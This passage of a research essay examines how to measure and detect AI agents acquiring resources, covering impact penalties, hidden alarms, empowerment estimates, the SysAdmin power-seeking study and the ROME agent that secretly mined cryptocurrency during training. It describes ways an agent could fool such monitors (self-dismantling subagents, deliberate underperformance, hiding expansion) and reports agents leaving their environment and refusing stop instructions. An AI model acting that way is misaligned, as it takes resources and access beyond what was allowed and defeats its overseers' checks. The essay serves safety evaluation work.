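If the measurement ranks plans in the wrong order, no procedure for setting the weight can help. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a chemical plant whose AI is rewarded for production and penalised for the mass of waste it releases. One reaction might produce a small amount of toxic waste, and another a larger amount of harmless oxygen. The penalty favours the toxic reaction, so the plant runs that reaction unless the weight is heavy enough to shut the plant down.

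The same can happen with acquisition. A stolen password might raise average attainable value by 0.02, and a large but ordinary payment might raise it by 0.05. Any threshold low enough to detect the password also flags the payment. Armstrong's subagents are a more extreme case, since their measured impact is zero. Designers would need to know that the ratio holds for every plan the agent might find, including ones nobody has thought of, and tests in a few small worlds can't establish that.

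When a dangerous plan has a higher measured impact than a reasonable one, a tripwire can separate them with a smaller gap than a penalty needs. For example, a threshold of 12 separates a reasonable plan with an impact of 10 from a dangerous plan with an impact of 15, however large the dangerous plan's reward. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps the form of the penalty but sets its weight from observed losses, which suits harms small enough to learn from.

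### Penalising, halting or asking

A hidden alarm that only halts the agent puts much less pressure on the measurement than a penalty does. In *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* (2025), Matt MacDermott shows how much this could matter. In his hypothetical, the designers' training ideas produce an aligned AI, one with the goals they intended, 10% of the time. Their test passes 90% of aligned AIs and 10% of misaligned ones, but a slight change to an AI is enough to alter its result.

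If the designers train an AI to pass the test, a misaligned AI will probably learn to pass while staying misaligned, so the chance of an aligned result remains about 10%. If they save the test for the end, discard any AI that fails and try another idea, the chance rises to 50%, because equal numbers of aligned and misaligned AIs pass. MacDermott admits that the 10% is an intuition about how training would go, whereas the 50% follows mathematically from the assumptions. A commenter objected that training ideas probably succeed or fail together, which would make trying another one less useful.

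Halting and replacing agents still selects for those that the alarm misses. Suppose that half of all candidate agents don't expand, 40% expand in ways that the alarm detects and 10% expand in ways that it doesn't. Discarding every agent that sets off the alarm raises the share that expand undetected from 10% to about 17%. Training agents to avoid the alarm could raise that share to 50%, if all the agents that the alarm used to detect learned to hide their expansion.

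An evaluator can still train on some measurements. A reply to MacDermott, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues that some measures are more useful in training and others in reserve. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026), an overview of the debate about language models, tentatively favours using some measures in training, but agrees that a measure is much more useful for evaluation if it hasn't been used in training. An evaluator could therefore use 15 proxy goals in the penalty and keep another 15 for a hidden alarm. The alarm would help against an agent that had learned to avoid changing the first 15, but not against Armstrong's subagents.

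*Towards a New Impact Measure* suggests a further check for agents that try to manipulate their readings, for example by delaying gains until the measurement period ends or by taking early steps to lower a later reading. The check penalises any action that doesn't make the agent's own goal more attainable than doing nothing would. Programming a subagent to dismantle itself doesn't help an agent make chairs, so the check might detect it. But the agent could write that instruction and a useful one in the same step, and the essay concedes that the simple version of the check needs fine-grained actions. The evaluator also has to know the agent's goal. Ordinary acquisition would pass the check, because buying machines does help the agent make chairs.

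Lindner and colleagues suggest another response to a high reading, which is to ask the designer for feedback. A person can find out what a machine is for and whether anyone approved it, which they couldn't learn from attainable values. How much work this takes depends on how rare real expansion is. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, one of which is a real expansion, and the alarm detects 99% of expansions and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary actions. The person would receive about eleven questions a day, ten of them about ordinary work. One workshop could manage that, but a company running thousands of such agents would have to raise the threshold and miss more of the smaller expansions.

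## What has been measured in language-model agents

The calculations so far assume that the evaluator can work out the best an agent could do on each proxy goal. *Towards a New Impact Measure* defines that value by a search in which the agent uses its own model of the world to look a fixed number of steps ahead and picks the best action at each step. This search is feasible in a gridworld but not for a language model that operates a computer, because nobody can read the probability of each next state from the model's billions of weights, and a real server allows far too many sequences of commands to search.

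### Success rates in place of attainable value

The evaluator can still run the agent and see how often it succeeds. One way is to copy the agent's machine just after an action, make a second copy in which the agent did nothing, and ask the agent in each copy to pursue a proxy goal stated in ordinary words. If it succeeds in $k_{\text{act}}$ of $n$ runs in the first copy and $k_{\text{nothing}}$ of $n$ in the second, the estimated gain is

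$$\frac{k_{\text{act}} - k_{\text{nothing}}}{n}.$$

Suppose the milling machine raises the workshop agent's success rate for kitchens from 40% to 70%. With 50 runs in each copy, the typical error in the difference is about 0.095, so a gain of 0.30 would be easy to distinguish from chance. Smaller gains require far more runs. Detecting a rise of 0.03 in the average success rate takes about 5,000 runs in each copy, however they are divided among the goals, and the evaluator has to repeat them for every action.

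An agent's success rate also depends on its setup. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, modified the administration site of an online shop so that an agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page and log in before starting its tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4o logged in on 137 of 182 attempts when it could remember its previous step. Without that memory it failed all 20 attempts, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini failed all 182 even with it. An evaluator who tested GPT-4o only without memory would conclude that finding the password page does not help it.

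A weaker agent can appear to gain more from the same access. On the ordinary version of the site, where agents start logged in, GPT-4o completed about 15% of the site's tasks and GPT-4o-mini about 9%. If those rates also held after a manual login, starting logged in would raise GPT-4o-mini's success rate from zero to 9%, but GPT-4o's only from about 11% to 15%, because GPT-4o can usually log in by itself. Establishing the gain would take about 1,500 runs in each copy for GPT-4o and about 90 for GPT-4o-mini.

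*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* shows that extra options can't lower the best value an agent can attain. A real agent's success rate could still fall just after it acquires something useful, because with more tools it may choose the wrong one.

The agent could also fail on purpose. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which a model did worse when researchers told it that they wouldn't deploy it if it answered more than half of its questions correctly. An agent might not need a subagent to keep its readings flat, since it could try less hard at the proxy goals. But it would have to know how well it would have done without the new resource, so that it could lower its performance to about that level.

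Testing the agent on its own goal instead would require knowing that goal, and Turner warns that a reward function doesn't specify a trained system's goals. He argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, so an agent rewarded for putting trash in a bin may come to care about trash, or something else that accompanied the reward, rather than the reward itself. In 2025 he conceded that he hadn't understood how language models might already have thoughts about reward before this training begins, and how the training could strengthen those thoughts. He considers whether trained systems come to care about reward an empirical question.

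### Empowerment, which needs no goals

Song and colleagues object that a benchmark with a few fixed goals can miss an agent that pursues something else. They propose measuring empowerment instead. Their version asks how much knowing the agent's action $a$ in state $s$ improves a prediction of the state $s_*$ a random number of steps later:

$$\mathcal{E} = \mathbb{E}_{s}\left[I(a; s_* \mid s)\right].$$

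Here $I$ is mutual information, measured in bits. If knowing the action makes the next state four times as likely, that case contributes $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits, and a case where the action makes no difference contributes zero.

The classical definition of empowerment takes the maximum over all the ways an agent could choose its actions. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) compares classical empowerment and average attainable value with a stricter standard, on which one situation gives at least as much power as another only if attainable value is at least as high for every goal. When this standard ranks two situations, the two measures can't contradict each other. They can disagree when each situation offers something the other lacks, as with a wealthy person who is housebound and a poor person who can travel.

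Song and colleagues call their measure effective empowerment because it uses the actions the agent actually takes. An agent with a key it never uses therefore scores the same as an agent without one. The score also depends on the agent's set-up. When the researchers removed the instruction to reason before acting, effective empowerment in one small game fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits.

They draw on earlier theory that connects empowerment with average reward. If goals are spread evenly over the possible states and the agent is roughly rational, high empowerment guarantees a minimum average reward across goals. But an agent with low empowerment may still do well. The guarantee also depends on evenly spread goals, which Krakovna thought would mostly concern irrelevant details.

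### How the estimator works

In a small game, researchers can estimate empowerment by counting how often each action leads to each state. Counting fails with text because different words can describe the same state, as in "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2". Song and colleagues' estimator, EELMA, first uses a pretrained language model to turn each observation and action into a short list of numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers.

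It then trains two scores on recorded runs. The first rates how well a future observation fits the present observation, and the second rates how well it fits the present observation and the action together. It trains both to distinguish the future that actually followed from futures taken from other runs. The second score minus the first measures how much the action helps predict the future, and the average difference is the estimate of empowerment. The estimator doesn't use the agent's goals or rewards.

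The researchers tested EELMA in text versions of three gridworlds and the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between rods. They could calculate empowerment directly in these environments because they had access to the underlying states. The rank correlation between EELMA's estimates and the directly calculated values was between 0.80 and 0.94, where 1 means that both put every state in the same order. When the researchers rephrased the descriptions of a gridworld, the typical error was 0.30 bits for counting and 0.05 bits for EELMA.

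A good rank correlation is enough to find the states where an agent has the most influence, but an alarm with a fixed threshold also requires accurate magnitudes. EELMA's average estimates are sometimes negative, which is impossible for true mutual information. Its approximation introduces an error that may not cancel when training is imperfect or uses a limited number of alternative futures.

### Buttons, logs and predictable agents

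The objection that empowerment depends on how a designer encodes actions is older than language-model agents. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes an agent that can press a button to cut the power to a million houses. Because the agent can only press it or not, the button adds at most one bit of empowerment. If the designer replaced the button with eight switches, each controlling an eighth of the houses, the 256 combinations could add as many as eight bits, even though the agent could black out the same houses.

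The opposite error occurs if the observations include a record of everything the agent does. The record depends perfectly on the agent's actions, so empowerment is at its maximum even if nobody reads the record. A language-model agent's commands usually go into such a record, so an evaluator would have to exclude it from the observations, along with anything else that merely repeats the agent's output.

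*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner's thesis, objects that empowerment can jump when the designer changes how far ahead to look. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the concept, explains that empowerment counts only influence the agent can sense, and that an agent's estimate of it depends on how good its model of the world is. Money in an account that never appears on the agent's screen might therefore add nothing to its empowerment.

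Effective empowerment can also miss resource acquisition by a predictable agent. If an agent diverts money every time it gets the chance, knowing its action doesn't improve a prediction made from the state alone, so that step scores zero. If it diverts the money 99% of the time, the step can't score more than about 0.08 bits, however much money is involved. To detect the acquisition, an evaluator would need to compare the agent with others that behave differently in the same situation.

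### Websites, tools and passwords

Song and colleagues then used EELMA on WebArena, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks on websites modeled on real ones. In three of its four areas, models with higher empowerment generally earned more reward, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. There was no such relationship in the shopping area, where the researchers think difficulty reasoning about prices limited success. The study tested only four models, and the correlation across all 16 combinations of model and area was 0.39.

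In one of the errors, Qwen2.5-32B did badly on tasks involving a copy of Reddit, but its empowerment was fairly high. In 40% of its runs it had left the copy and gone to outside websites, including the real Reddit. Song and colleagues treat this as a distortion because it didn't help with the tasks. But a safety evaluator looking for acquisition would want to know that an agent had reached systems outside its intended environment, and a list of goals confined to the copied websites might not have revealed it.

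The results with tools were mixed. On airline tasks from a customer-service benchmark, empowerment rose with model size, from 0.59 to 0.74, and so did reward. On retail tasks, where the models succeeded only 3–7% of the time, the smaller models had higher empowerment. They invented many different invalid commands and got many different error messages. This is similar to the problem with written notes, because the agent's output affected the future without giving the agent control over anything useful.

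The login experiment comes closest to measuring a gain in access. Typing valid login details scored an average of 0.268 bits, and typing invalid ones averaged −0.094. The difference was clear for passwords alone, but for usernames it could have been due to chance, since there were only 22 invalid entries. The researchers suggest that empowerment could help monitors notice an agent taking control of administrator privileges without needing a list of such actions.

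That suggestion goes beyond what the experiment showed. The agent needed the login for its assigned tasks, so a high score marked a step that was important but authorised. Using the score as an alarm would bring back the problem of false alarms. The recorded runs also included many successful logins and what followed them. An estimator built from runs in which no agent got a certain kind of access would have had no examples of what that access makes possible.

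Song and colleagues acknowledge that empowerment leaves out influence over other agents' beliefs and decisions. Oberman's paper studies a system that can only give advice. A person follows the advice with probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. Reliance on the adviser changes according to

$$\varepsilon_{t+1} = (1-\delta)\,\varepsilon_t + \eta\,(1-\varepsilon_t),$$

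where $\eta$ is how strongly a message builds reliance and $\delta$ is how quickly reliance fades. With $\eta = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.01$, it grows from zero to 0.38 after ten messages and approaches 0.83. Oberman describes this as the adviser's equivalent of acquiring resources.

A message can build reliance while recommending exactly what the person would have done anyway, so a monitor that checks how far each message changes the person's behaviour would miss it at any threshold. Proxy goals about what the person ends up doing could reveal the reliance, but only if the evaluator tested the adviser with the person who had come to rely on it. The test might also have to be long. In one of Oberman's examples, the best strategy for an adviser seeking approval never builds reliance in sessions of fifteen rounds but does in sessions of sixteen. These results are theoretical and don't draw on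 measurements of people's reliance on language models.

### Looking for acquisition directly

Attainable value concerns what an agent can do. Summerfield and colleagues distinguish this ability from *propensity*, an agent's tendency to do something without instructions. They criticise studies of scheming (a model covertly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend) for relying on anecdotes and often lacking control conditions. An evaluator who wants to know whether agents actually gather resources has to study propensity too.

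*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) put language models in charge of a Linux computer in an isolated environment. Each model received ten maintenance tasks in a row, with up to 25 turns for each. Another language model then judged whether the first model's commands went beyond what the tasks required. It looked for five categories of behaviour: self-preservation, increasing autonomy, resource acquisition, modification of the environment and strategic concealment.

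Seven models each did the ten tasks ten times under each of four conditions, for 2,800 runs. In some conditions the researchers warned the model that they would terminate it if it passed fewer than 70% of its tests, or that they would review its work for shortcuts. The judge flagged 51 runs, or 1.8%, and human reviewers agreed with 40 of them. The corrected rates ranged from zero for Grok 4 Fast to 5.56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

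Even the highest rate may reflect confusion as much as a tendency to seek power, because Gemini 2.5 Pro often started the next task in its queue before anyone asked it to, guessing what the task involved from its name. The threat of termination didn't increase power-seeking. The judge flagged 7 of 700 tasks (1%) with the threat alone and 14 of 700 (2%) with neither warning, a difference that could be due to chance. The rate was 8.7% for tasks that took 16 to 20 turns and 1.0% for those that took five or fewer.

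The low rates depend partly on what the researchers counted. They tuned the judge not to flag unnecessary use of administrator privileges when this was standard practice. They also counted refusals to stop separately from power-seeking. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60–70% of the security alerts with instructions to abandon a task, even though they contained the correct code, because it classified them as attempts at manipulation. GPT-5.2 refused to stop in about 40% of runs.

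The 40 confirmed cases may also be an undercount. The human reviewers checked a sample of the 2,749 tasks the judge labeled harmless, found no mistakes, and assumed there were none in the rest. If they had checked 300, for example, a miss rate of about 1% would still have been plausible, which would mean about 27 more cases.

In *SysAdmin*, Azarm and colleagues describe measuring the gap between what an agent acquires and what it needs, but their results are scores from a judge, not amounts of money, storage or computing time. An evaluator couldn't add these scores up to detect slow accumulation. The researchers recommend tests lasting days or weeks, since theirs may have been too short for models to see much benefit in gathering resources.

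### A judge that knew what to look for

To check that their judge could recognise power-seeking, Azarm and colleagues instructed one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to engage in it. They told it to acquire more privileges, expand its work beyond the assigned tasks and persist when told to stop. The judge flagged all 40 runs, and human reviewers agreed. This is good evidence that the judge detects more than about 93% of power-seeking this explicit.

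This test is weak evidence about forms of acquisition that nobody anticipated. The model was instructed to produce much the same behaviour that the judge was told to look for, and it had no reason to disguise it. Gemini 2.5 Pro also both produced the examples and judged them. If it fails to recognise some kinds of resource, the test wouldn't have revealed that.

Flagging a whole run is also easier than flagging a single action, because the judge needs to catch only one of the suspicious actions in the run. If it catches each one 20% of the time, it will flag about 99% of runs with 20 such actions but only 20% of runs with one. In a harder test, people who hadn't seen the five categories would invent ways of gaining resources, hide one at a time in ordinary work, and count how many the judge flags.

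### Computing power diverted during training

*Let It Flow* (2025), by the team that built an agent called ROME, reports that the agent acquired resources without being asked to. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) describes the team as affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba. ROME is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to carry out tasks such as writing and repairing software. During training, it diverted some of the team's graphics processors, the chips used to train AI, to mining cryptocurrency. It also opened a connection from a server to an outside computer, which could have let someone bypass the usual controls on incoming traffic.

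The first sign came from Alibaba Cloud's firewall, not from any measurement of the agent. The firewall flagged attempts to reach the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team initially suspected an ordinary security problem, such as a faulty setting or an outside intruder, but the alerts recurred across training runs with no clear pattern. When the team compared the alert times with the training records, they found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The agent's logs showed it starting the actions responsible.

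*Let It Flow* reports that the tasks neither requested nor required this behaviour, and calls it an instrumental side effect of training the agent to use tools. There is good evidence that the agent did this, but it is less clear why. The agent may have treated computing power or money as useful for its tasks, or it may have tried commands like those in its training text. The account includes no control condition that could separate these explanations, and it gives no figures for how much computing power the agent diverted.

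A proxy set of programming tasks would probably not have detected the mining, because diverting processors to mining doesn't help an agent repair software and might slow it down. Goals that require money could have detected it, but only if the agent could later spend the proceeds. If each episode began in a fresh environment and the agent remembered nothing about the account, its success rate on those goals would have stayed the same, even though the owners were losing computing power and someone might have been gaining money.

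Calculating true attainable value might not have helped either. If the agent could start mining at any time, the measured gain would be close to zero, as with the milling machine that is always for sale.

A goal such as "send this file to a machine outside the company" would have made the outside connection easier to detect, because an agent that could reach an outside computer should do better at it than one that couldn't. But the evaluator would have had to think of including such a goal, and the copies used for testing would have had to preserve the connection. A well-isolated test environment would normally block the connection and hide the gain.

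The number of test runs needed would have been another obstacle. The team trained ROME on more than a million recorded runs. Checking just one action in each, with 5,000 test runs after the action and 5,000 after doing nothing, would have taken more than ten billion test runs. An evaluator could have tested only a few suspicious actions, and would have needed some other way of finding them.

The firewall could monitor all traffic continuously because it matched traffic against known patterns and didn't need to estimate what the agent could achieve. But for the same reason, it might not have detected an agent that used the same processors for a private calculation without sending anything over the network. To detect that, the team would have had to compare the computing time the agent's assigned jobs should have used with the time the processors were busy.
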